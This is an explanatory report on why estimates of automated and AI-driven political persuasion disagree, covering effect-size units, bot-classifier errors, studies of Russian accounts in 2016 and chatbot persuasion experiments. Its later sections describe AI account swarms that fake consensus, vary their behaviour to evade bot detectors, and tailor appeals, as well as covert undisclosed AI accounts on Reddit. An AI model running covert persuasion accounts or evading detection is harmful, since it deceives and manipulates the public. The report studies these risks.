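# Why estimates of automated persuasion's real-world effect disagree so widely

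## What an estimate of persuasion measures

Automated persuasion is the use of software to change what people think or do, most often about politics. The software may write a message, choose who receives it, spread it, or argue the case in conversation. Estimates of its effect vary widely. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) detected no meaningful link between Americans' contact with Russian accounts before the 2016 presidential election and changes in their attitudes or votes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that one chatbot moved opinion on British political issues by almost 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Conversations in that experiment lasted about nine minutes on average.

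Much of the apparent conflict arises because the estimates average over different people and situations. The Twitter study followed people who scrolled past posts for months in ordinary life, while the chatbot experiment recruited paid participants to discuss a political issue with a machine.

A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. Bots can post, repost and follow at almost no cost per message, which makes them useful for spreading material widely. They are often part of an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway a public, usually through accounts or outlets that hide who runs them. Such an operation can also use paid staff who pose as ordinary citizens. The Russian accounts of 2016 were part of an influence operation run by the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government.

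Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose or write a message for them. Generative AI has made the writing easy. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) describe the fear of a "manipulation machine" that infers someone's personality from the text they read and then produces a matching advertisement with no human involved. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring adds much. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

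Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can write a message that people read once or hold a conversation and answer objections as they come up. The format affects how much people have to participate, as well as how persuasive the model is. Someone can read a post in their feed in a second without having agreed to, while a chatbot conversation requires a person who is willing to keep typing.

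### Receiving and accepting

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller separated two steps in persuasion. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and only then can accept or reject it. Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model adds a third step to explain survey answers. He argued that people rarely have a fixed opinion on each issue, so they form an answer on the spot from the ideas that come most readily to mind.

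The people who are easiest to reach with political messages may also be the hardest to persuade. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) sets out a theory in which people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at noticing, and so resisting, those that clash with their values.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested this on Canada's 1988 election, which parties fought largely over free trade with the United States. Reception roughly matched the theory's prediction, as 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not follow the predicted pattern, since aware voters were no more likely than others to form their opinion in line with their values. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still judged the core model sound but conceded that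 his book had neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape. The division into reception and acceptance is older than the book and does not depend on whether the rest of the model is right.

Research on AI persuasion has mostly measured the second step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and then tested the first step with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, fewer than one per hundred users reached.

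### From one exposure to a whole population

The two steps extend into a chain that runs from a single contact to a change in public opinion:

population effect = reach × share who pay attention × effect per attentive exposure × persistence − offset

Reach is the share of the population exposed to the message. Exposure means that a person encounters the message, not just that someone sends or posts it. Multiplying the two middle terms gives the effect per exposure, which is the average change in a person who encounters the message compared with a similar person who does not. Persistence is the fraction of the immediate change that remains at a later measurement.

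The offset includes what would have happened anyway and whatever the other side's replies undo. A well-run experiment already subtracts what would have happened anyway, because its comparison group is exposed to the same news, but it usually doesn't subtract the effect of the replies. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the two-step model to citizens who face two opposing flows of communication, as they normally do in an election. If two parties use equally good chatbots on the same voters, each bot can be persuasive while their combined average effect is close to zero.

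Take a hypothetical country of ten million adults and a chatbot that moves people by 10 scale points per exposure, a figure that already allows for those who pay no attention. The chatbot reaches 1% of adults, or 100,000 people. A month later 40% of the shift remains, so those people are on average 4 points from where they would have been. Averaged over the whole country, and with no replies from opponents, the effect is

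0.01 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.04 scale points.

Both 10 and 0.04 are correct estimates for the same system. A campaign can use the 10 to judge what it gets from a person who talks to the bot, while an observer can use the 0.04 to judge how far the country has moved.

Reach can vary more than persuasiveness can. In this example, reach could grow a hundredfold before it hit 100%, but a 10-point effect could grow at most tenfold on a 100-point scale. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that in practice, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

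Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the people a campaign reaches respond like the people researchers studied, and often they don't. Strong Republicans had the most contact with the Russian accounts, but they could not become much more supportive of Donald Trump. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found signs that their paid survey participants engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people who came through the Meta advertisements did.

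### What random assignment and a control group provide

People who come across a message in ordinary life differ from people who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the message with the effect of whatever led people to it. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured or can cancel out by following the same people over time. For this reason, Eady and colleagues caution that they cannot confidently call their estimates causal.

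Random assignment deals with the problem by letting chance decide who gets the message, so the groups are alike on average in every respect, including ones nobody recorded. The control group does not get the message, and the difference between the groups afterwards estimates its effect. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 participants to a pro-immigration chatbot (which presented itself to some as a human and to others as an AI), a video of a teacher making the same case, or a placebo video on an unrelated subject. In a survey experiment like this one, recruited participants see the message because the survey shows it to them. A field trial also assigns people by chance, but they encounter the message in ordinary life, and many of the people a campaign targets never look at it.

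Even a perfect experiment has some error due to chance. The chatbot in that study moved support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.027. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at that level, extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 0.31 to 0.42. When such an interval includes zero, the finding is a null result, meaning that the estimated effect cannot be distinguished from zero. A null result does not prove that there is no effect, because the interval may also include effects large enough to matter.

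How much weaker depends on the size of the effect. Suppose answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 2 × (2.8 × 25 / *d*)² people in each group. That is about 100 people per group for the hypothetical chatbot's 10-point effect on its users, and about six million for its 0.04-point effect on the population. An ordinary national survey would therefore return a null result even if the chatbot worked very well on everyone who used it.

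### One set of answers, several headline numbers

Researchers also report effects in different units. In a hypothetical experiment, ten people in a control group rate a policy 15, 20, 30, 40, 45, 45, 60, 70, 85 and 90 out of 100. Ten others talk to a chatbot first, and each then rates the policy exactly 10 points higher than a counterpart in the control group. If anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the control group has four supporters and the chatbot group has six, so the same effect can be reported as 10 points on the rating scale or as a 20 percentage point increase in support.

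| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale points | average of 60 against average of 50 | 10 |
| Standard deviations | 10 divided by about 25 | 0.4 |
| Percentage points of people | 60% supporters against 40% | 20 |
| Relative increase in supporters | 6 against 4 | 50% |
| Odds ratio | (6 ÷ 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 6) | 2.25 |

Every row is correct. The odds of support are the number of supporters divided by the number of non-supporters, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. When support is rare, an odds ratio can make a small change look large. A rise from 1% to 2% of people gives an odds ratio of about 2, but adds only one supporter per hundred people. The number of supporters also depends on the score required to count as one. If a supporter must score at least 60, both groups have four supporters, and the measured effect of the same conversation is zero percentage points.

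The terms used in published papers add to the confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues report movement along their scale in "percentage points", a term this report uses only for a change of one in every hundred people. A shift of nearly 12 points on their scale does not mean that 12 people in every hundred changed sides. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on that study and a related one, compares chatbot effects on a 0 to 100 scale with a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choice from political advertising, and concludes that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". That may be so, but this comparison is between an average position on a scale and a share of voters.

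Chen and colleagues report the effect of one experiment in two units. On an index of three questions, the effect was 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 points if the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100. On the single question of whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, support rose by about 13 percentage points.

Economists often use a further measure, the persuasion rate: among people who would not have taken an action without the message, the share who take it because of the message. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, give the usual formula as

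*f* = (*y*_T − *y*_C) / (*e*_T − *e*_C) × 1 / (1 − *y*_0)

where *y*_T and *y*_C are the shares who act in the treated and control groups, *e*_T and *e*_C are the shares who actually met the message, and *y*_0 is the share who would have acted without it. Dividing by the gap in exposure corrects for people who had the chance to see the message and ignored it. The last factor removes those who needed no persuading.

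In the best-known example, *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000. The same estimates imply that the channel convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, similarly puts the persuasion rate at 0.94% on the widest assumption about reach and about 9.45% if the rhetoric reached a tenth as many people. Jun and Lee warn that the formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual population. Without data on exposure, even a clean experiment can establish only a minimum, and the true rate could lie anywhere between that and 100%.

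### Questions to ask of any estimate

- Who met the message, and did they choose to? Participants in the main chatbot experiments took part in a study, and in the US election experiment that Vargiu and Nai also discuss they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Hackenburg and colleagues call the willingness of people to sustain such conversations outside a survey a "critical bottleneck".

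- What did the comparison group get? Chen and colleagues' chatbot beat the placebo video by 0.363 points but beat the teacher's video by only 0.014, a difference they could not tell apart from zero. The first number shows that the chatbot persuades, and the second bears on whether it adds anything to what campaigns can already do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group also chatted with an AI, about neutral subjects such as recycling, which separates the effect of the argument from that of simply having a conversation.

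- What did the researchers count as persuasion? Some evaluations ask people how convincing a message seems. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cautions that a better opinion of a message need not bring any change of attitude, and Chen and colleagues fault OpenAI for resting a risk rating of its o1 model mainly on such judgements. Opinion and action can part ways too. Zaller, looking back in 2012, cited evidence that voters repeat their party's line in surveys but give it little weight when they vote.

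- When did they measure it? A questionnaire minutes after a conversation catches the chatbot's arguments while they are still uppermost in people's minds. Five weeks later, the effect on Chen and colleagues' index had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 points, a persistence of 57%. On the tuition question alone, the gain in supporters fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, a persistence nearer 40%. Repeated contact might push the other way: Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, describe a general belief among researchers that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and build up over many. An experiment with one conversation cannot test the second half of that belief.

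## Studies of bots and covert accounts on social media

Covert accounts on social media can reach people repeatedly, which a single conversation in an experiment cannot. Users see these accounts' posts over months, mixed in with posts from friends and newspapers. To measure the posts' effect, researchers must first identify the accounts, and bots have proved hard to identify.

### Counting bots

A bot classifier is a program that learns from examples. Researchers collect accounts they already believe to be bots or people and measure many features of each, and the program finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes the classifier that became Botometer, probably the tool social scientists have used most. It uses 1,150 features, such as the age of the account, the time between posts, the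 mix of nouns and verbs, and the emotional tone of the wording. Each account gets a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that look more like the ones labeled as bots.

Varol and colleagues first trained their bot detector on about 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught with a honeypot (a decoy that attracts spammers) and 16,000 human accounts. On accounts from this collection, the detector gave a randomly chosen bot a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human 95% of the time. Varol and colleagues then labelled 3,000 newer accounts by hand, with the help of four volunteers, and on these the figure fell to 85%. The hand labels were uncertain too, since two people labelling the same account agreed only 75% of the time on average.

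Varol and colleagues then scored about 14 million active English-language accounts. A classifier trained on the older bots gave an estimate of 9% bots, while one trained on the newer, hand-labelled accounts gave estimates as high as 15%. Twitter's own estimate in 2014 was between 5% and 8.5%. The estimates differ partly because of what each group counted as a bot. The older bots mostly scored around 0.9 and the newer ones around 0.6, so a classifier trained only on the older kind missed many of the newer. Some accounts are also run by a person and a program together, and the team was unsure how to label them.

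When bots are rare, even a good classifier can flag more people than bots. Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of bots and 90% of people. In a sample of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 45 of the 50 bots and 95 of the 950 people. That is 140 accounts, or 14% of the sample, and about two thirds of them belong to people. A researcher who reported that 14% of accounts were bots would overstate the number of bots almost threefold.

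Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the right answer. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the classifier wrongly flags 12% of people rather than 10%, the same 14% implies that only 2.6% of accounts are bots. Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% on their labelled accounts. At that rate, a platform with no bots would appear to be 15% bots, which is also the top of their estimate for Twitter. The rate for ordinary users is probably lower, because the hand-labelled sample deliberately included many high-scoring accounts, but the error is still large relative to the estimate.

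Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts every day for three months. Nearly half were easy cases: members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament, and bots that mostly identify themselves as bots. The rest came from accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser weighted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, and flagged every account that scored above 0.76, a cut-off from an earlier study of German political parties. Humans made up 41% of the flagged accounts, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts. Most of these politicians had not been tweeting. Scores also changed over the three months, and 27% of the self-declared bots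 in the main set crossed the cut-off at least once.

Published figures also differ because studies measure different things. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list a Pew Research Center study in which automated accounts posted two thirds of tweets linking to popular websites, a second study in which bots posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 US election, and a third in which bots made up 9.9% of German parties' followers. The first two figures are shares of tweets, and the third is a share of accounts. A few very active accounts can post a large share of all tweets, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The studies also used different cut-offs for classifying an account as a bot (Pew used 0.43).

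Later tools do better on test data. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a score of 99% for version 4 of Botometer, compared with 95% for the original on the same measure. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that such benchmarks are often too easy, because a random sample of humans contains few who behave like bots. A fairer test would use people who post as often as bots but do not coordinate with anyone.

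Language models remove some of the old clues that an account is automated, since its posts no longer have to be repetitive or clumsy. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) therefore combines signs of AI-written text with profile settings and patterns of behaviour. One of its measures is how well an account's sequence of actions compresses, because repetitive sequences compress well and human ones tend to compress less. Asking a language model to spot bots has worked poorly so far, at least with modest models. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, prompted four open models, all much weaker than the best models of 2026, to classify accounts from a standard Twitter benchmark. They were right between 46% and 67% of the time.

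These errors affect any study of influence that relies on a bot classifier. If two thirds of the "bots" in a dataset are really people who post a lot, then a study that compares users who encountered them with users who didn't is mostly measuring exposure to heavy posters. Even a perfect count of bots would not show whether anyone read their posts.

### Posts made, posts delivered, posts read

The best-known number from 2016 is an estimate of delivery. In October 2017 Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, prepared written testimony for the US Senate about the Internet Research Agency. As PBS reported from the Associated Press, 120 pages that the agency had set up posted material about 80,000 times between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook's figures fall at different points between writing a post and having a reader:

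| What Facebook counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Posts made | 80,000 |
| People whose feeds received a post directly from the agency's pages | about 29 million |
| People who may have received one, once sharing is included | about 126 million |
| People who saw one | unknown |
| The posts as a share of News Feed content | about 1 in 23,000 |

KJRH, a television station that carried CNN's report on the testimony, explained that some of the 126 million may have scrolled past the post or not logged in that day. Other outlets were less careful. Stretch had written that these people "may have been served" a story, but PYMNTS's headline was *Russian Fake News Seen By 126M Americans On Facebook*. The Week's *Facebook now estimates that Russian trolls reached more than half* divided 126 million by Facebook's 213 million monthly US users and suggested that Russian ads had reached more than half of them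 during the election. But the estimate included unpaid posts, some from as late as nine months after the vote. Facebook put the audience for the agency's ads at 11.4 million.

The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson (2019) wrote in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* that 126 million Americans "were exposed" to the content. She cited a *New York Times* article whose headline said that Russian "influence" had reached them. A guess about how many people had received the content had become a claim about influence, though nobody had measured their opinions.

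Facebook's preferred comparison can mislead in the other direction. Refinery29 (2017) quoted Stretch's calculation that, if each post were a television commercial, a viewer would have to watch more than 600 hours to see one. That average would describe every user's feed only if the posts had been spread evenly. They could just as well have been common in some feeds and absent from most, and the average would be the same.

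Twitter's numbers are also hard to compare. The company counted 288 million views of Russian posts in two and a half months, but one person can account for many views. It also counted 1.4 million interactions, such as likes and replies, which leaves out people who read a post without interacting. Eady and colleagues estimated from a sample of users that about 63% had at least one Russian post in their feed during the eight months before the election, which would be 32 million of Twitter's roughly 51 million American users.

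### Linking feeds to survey answers

Two research teams matched Twitter's records to repeated surveys of the same people. Both used Twitter's list of accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, so they avoided the errors of bot classifiers, though Twitter has never explained in detail how it drew up the list. People did most of the work behind these accounts. Joshua Tucker, a co-author of the 2016 study, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that he and his colleagues were studying people in Russia who posed as Americans, not bots. The results therefore apply to automated accounts only to the extent that software posts similar things to similar audiences.

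In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The polling firm YouGov had interviewed them in October and November 2017 for a different experiment. Bail and colleagues counted a person as having interacted with a Russian account if that person followed it, liked or retweeted its posts, liked a post that mentioned it, or followed someone who mentioned it. By this broad definition, 19% of the sample had ever interacted with one. On average, these interactions made up 0.1% of a person's likes, mentions and retweets.

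The researchers looked for changes between the two interviews in six outcomes:

- how warmly people rated the other party, from 0 to 100
- how they would feel about having a member of it as a relative, friend or colleague
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

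To get a clean before-and-after comparison, the study excluded anyone who had interacted with a Russian account before the first interview. That left 44 people who first interacted with one between interviews and 1,106 who did not. All six 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, included zero.

Bail and colleagues then looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, for which they had only a five-point question about ideology. This gave them 213 people with at least one interaction and 67 with three or more. They again found no significant effect, and the estimates leaned slightly towards less polarisation.

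The study by Eady and colleagues covers the election itself. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all of the roughly 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for Russian material. They counted a user as exposed to a post if it could have appeared in the user's feed. Nobody outside Twitter knew which posts a user had actually looked at, so this measure is an upper limit on how much of the Russian material users saw.

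Exposure to Russian posts was highly concentrated. One percent of respondents, about 15 people, had 70% of exposures, and 10% had 98%. Some concentration is normal on Twitter, but the top 1% had only 24% of exposures to national news media and 37% of exposures to politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary users, which accounted for 75% to 80% of exposures by election day.

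In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A handful of heavy recipients raised the average for Russian posts, and the median respondent had none.

Eady and colleagues tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their answers over time differently from people with fewer. They estimated that exposure changed the share voting for Donald Trump by −0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure (90% confidence interval −1.15 to 0.78). They found no significant movement towards Trump on eight policy issues or on political ideology, with estimates around 0.05 standard deviations in size.

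### How large an effect could these studies have missed?

Bail and colleagues had only 44 people in the key group. A simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, this is about 11 points, roughly the effect of the strongest chatbot in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes somewhat smaller effects detectable. But the main result can rule out only large effects, which researchers who study political advertising would not expect from a few tweets. The longer analysis, with 213 people, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations.

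The 2016 study is more informative because Eady and colleagues also used an equivalence test. In this test, the researcher picks an effect size that would matter and checks whether the data are incompatible with anything larger, rather than whether the effect differs from zero. For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and perceived polarisation, they could reject effects above 0.2 standard deviations, which is 5 scale points if the standard deviation is again 25. The test would not have ruled out an effect of 2 or 3 points, which a campaign would be very pleased to achieve.

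The voting estimate's interval, from −1.15 to 0.78, implies a standard error of about 0.59, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was about 1.6 percentage points or more. Eady and colleagues cite earlier research in which campaign advertising moved votes by about 0.7 points, and suggest that this might be an upper limit on the Russian posts' effect. If they are right, their survey was likely to produce a null result whether or not the posts had some effect. The paper's evidence about who received the posts is stronger, because it does not depend on detecting a small change in votes.

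Could an effect inside the interval have decided the election? Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 percentage points, which they describe as his closest. Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer still, but Hillary Clinton needed all three states, so Wisconsin is the right hurdle. At first sight the top of the interval, 0.78, just clears it. Two adjustments change the picture:

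1. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. To erase a lead of 0.77 points, only about 0.39% of voters have to switch.
2. The estimate is an average over Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. Spread over everyone, 0.78 points becomes 0.21 × 0.78, or about 0.16.

Since 0.16 is less than half of 0.39, even the largest effect in the interval is too small to account for Trump's win in Wisconsin. This assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin resembled those elsewhere, voted at the usual rate and did not pass the effect on to people who weren't on Twitter. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased, because a confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for bias from comparing people who differed to begin with.

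A survey that simply compares two groups would need roughly 260,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.39-point difference in vote share. A smaller survey could therefore miss an effect large enough to decide a close election, so ruling out such an effect requires an argument about reach as well as a survey.

### What the surveys leave out

Neither team could assign Russian posts at random, and Bail and colleagues note that sending such messages as an experiment would be highly unethical. The Russian accounts chose their audiences, and users chose whom to follow. Eady and colleagues reply that they tracked the same people over time and that most exposure was incidental, through retweets. They also measured exposure in three ways and got similar results. However, a factor that changed during the campaign and affected both a person's feed and their vote could still hide a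 real effect or produce a false one.

Both studies also cover only Twitter, which had far fewer American users than Facebook. Tucker told Hendrix that his team had no comparable data from Facebook and that the results should not be extended to it. Bail and colleagues note that their sample left out independents, who may be easier to persuade than committed partisans. The 2016 sample included independents, but few of them had much Russian material in their feeds.

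Jamieson's case for Russian influence rests less on covert social media accounts than on the emails that Russian military hackers stole from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman. On the afternoon of 7 October 2016, US intelligence agencies announced that Russia was behind the hacking. At about 4:05 p.m. the *Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women. At 4:32 p.m. WikiLeaks released the first of the campaign chairman's emails. According to Jamieson, coverage of the emails pushed the intelligence finding out of the news and gave reporters a Clinton scandal to set beside Trump's.

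This route does not depend on anyone following a Russian account. News media appeared far more often than Russian accounts in the feeds that Eady and colleagues collected, and up to one in eight voters were still undecided as election day approached. Jamieson also points to research on the 2000 and 2008 elections, in which a candidate who received more negative coverage tended to lose support. A shift of 78,000 votes across three states would have changed the winner. Jamieson shows that the hackers had a plausible way to influence many people, but does not estimate how many votes the emails moved. That would require a comparison with a campaign that had no leaks. Tucker agrees that his study has no bearing on this. An essay from CSMaP, his research centre at New York University, also distinguishes the effect of interference on the result from the threat any such attempt poses to national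 security.

The surveys did not measure trust in elections or what respondents thought other people believed. The second omission matters especially for bots, because many fake accounts can make an opinion look popular without arguing for it. People who disagree might keep their own view but stop voicing it. Eady and colleagues raise the possibility that the campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led some to doubt that the election was legitimate. If so, the journalists who reported 126 million possible deliveries as 126 million influenced voters contributed to that effect.

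### Studies that find effects

The most direct challenge to the null results comes from betting markets. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the Russian accounts posted about 35% less on Russian public holidays. Those dates have no obvious connection to American politics, so they work somewhat like random assignment. If the odds of a Republican win fell on those holidays, the accounts were probably having an effect.

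Over 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the implied probability of a Republican victory on the American betting site PredictIt was about 0.009 lower than on surrounding days, with a standard error of roughly 0.003. The Democrats' probability rose by about the same amount. An older market run from Iowa showed a similar pattern. Almond and colleagues suggest, by simple scaling, that eliminating Russian trolling altogether might have moved the odds by about 0.03.

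In a close race, a small change in vote share can produce a much larger change in the probability of winning. Suppose two candidates are level and forecasts of the final margin are typically off by 4 percentage points. A gain of 0.1 points in the expected margin then raises a candidate's chance of winning by about 0.01. Under these assumptions, the holiday dip corresponds to a change of less than 0.1 points in the margin. That is well within the interval that Eady and colleagues reported, so both findings could be correct.

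There are reasons to doubt the betting result. It is based on only fifteen holidays, and Almond and colleagues found no effect on the 2020 election odds, on an index of mood on Twitter or on share prices. A one-day pause also seems unlikely to change anyone's view of an election months away. Traders may have been reacting to whatever was circulating online that day, which would be an effect on attention more than on voters. Almond and colleagues don't attribute the result to the tweets alone, because Russian activity on Facebook and elsewhere probably dropped on the same days.

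Evidence that covert accounts affect what people see and share is easier to find. In the 2016 feeds, ordinary users did most of the spreading. Jamieson cites a Russian post about veterans and refugees that drew more than 720,000 likes, comments and shares on Facebook. According to Hendrix's summary of Robert Mueller's official investigation, American news outlets quoted Russian accounts as if they belonged to ordinary citizens. Almond and colleagues describe a working paper in which users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after Russian bots contacted them, though the paper does not claim that the bots caused the changes.

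Sharing a post takes almost no effort, and people mostly share what they already agree with. Shares widen a post's reach, but they aren't evidence that the sharer or anyone who later sees the post has changed their mind. Some of the apparent audience is also automated. Varol and colleagues found that simple bots mostly retweet one another, while humans retweet bots now and then but rarely address them. Bail and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research for often inferring a large influence on opinion from the content of Russian posts and the number of clicks they received.

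### Accounts that AI coordinates

The Russian operation was limited by its staff, who worked in shifts and took holidays. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models remove this limit. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. They could post at irregular times and in different styles, which would defeat detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work.

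The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is a "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly independent voices agree and people adjust their views to fit what they take to be majority opinion. Their paper makes an argument about capability and reports no new measurement of opinion. They say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and run.

Schroeder and colleagues cite the concentration of exposure to Russian accounts in 2016 as an example of what human-run operations could not overcome. The median user in the 2016 sample had no Russian posts in their feed in any given week of the campaign's last month, so posting ten times as much to the same audience would still have left that user with none. A swarm of AI accounts would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts never entered. Schroeder and colleagues think it could do this by mapping social networks and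 tailoring its appeals to each group. The part that most needs testing is whether real users would follow these accounts and share their posts.

Much of the newer work tests automated persuasion on simulated users. *IO Factory* (2026) is a simulator in which language models play the users, and researchers can vary the stages of a campaign and what appears in each feed. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested an idea close to synthetic consensus. The simulated users' wording grew more alike as they read a shared feed, but when the amount of exposure was the same, spreading a message across several sources had no reliable advantage. This is only mild evidence against the idea that several sources persuade more than one, because language models may not respond to social pressure as people do.

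Two small experiments put people in a group with AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 British and American participants discussed policy preferences and factual claims in a chat with three agents. All three agents opposed the participant throughout in one condition, while in another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. Participants rated their opinion before and after each of four rounds, so the experiment measured changes in their views. But with about 42 people in each condition, a simple comparison between conditions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

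*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a group from none to 75%. The participants, recruited from Chinese universities, had to agree on descriptions of abstract shapes. People have no prior attachment to a particular name for a shape, so they may give way more readily than they would on immigration or taxes. Only six people took part in the condition with the most agents.

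In both experiments the researchers placed people in the group, so neither can show whether a swarm would attract an audience. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) re-examines the closest thing to a test on a real platform, a covert trial in which University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, where people had come to argue.

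## Experiments on messages targeted at individuals

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI accounts to tailor their appeals to each community they enter. Researchers can test tailoring much more directly than covert accounts, because they can randomly assign people to get a tailored message or something else. The results still disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the comparison group got.

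A hypothetical campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. Each number is the shift in scale points compared with seeing no message.

| Strategy | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B for everyone | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A or B at random | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Each group's better message | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Each group's worse message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

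Targeting has an advantage of 5 points over no message, 1.25 points over a message picked at random, and 1 point over the best single message. Its advantage over a deliberately mismatched message is 2.5 points, which a researcher could report as doubling the effect. A campaign deciding whether to pay for personal data needs the 1-point figure, because it could send everyone the best single message without that data. The mismatched comparison can test a psychological theory, but a campaign would not choose to send everyone the wrong message.

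Even the 1-point gain exists only because the two groups have different best messages. If B moved the second group by just 1 point, A would be best for both, and the campaign would gain nothing by telling the groups apart, although A works three times as well on one as on the other.

### Personality and advertising on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by what they had "liked", but not by personality. Matz and colleagues used a database that linked Likes to personality tests to pick Likes typical of a trait, such as the science fiction series *Stargate* for introversion. They showed each audience ads written for its own personality or for the opposite one.

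The paper's headline is up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The counts behind it give these absolute rates:

| Campaign and outcome | Tailored ad | Comparison ad | Relative gain | Extra responses per 100,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 0.0151% | 0.0098% (mismatched) | 54% | 5 |
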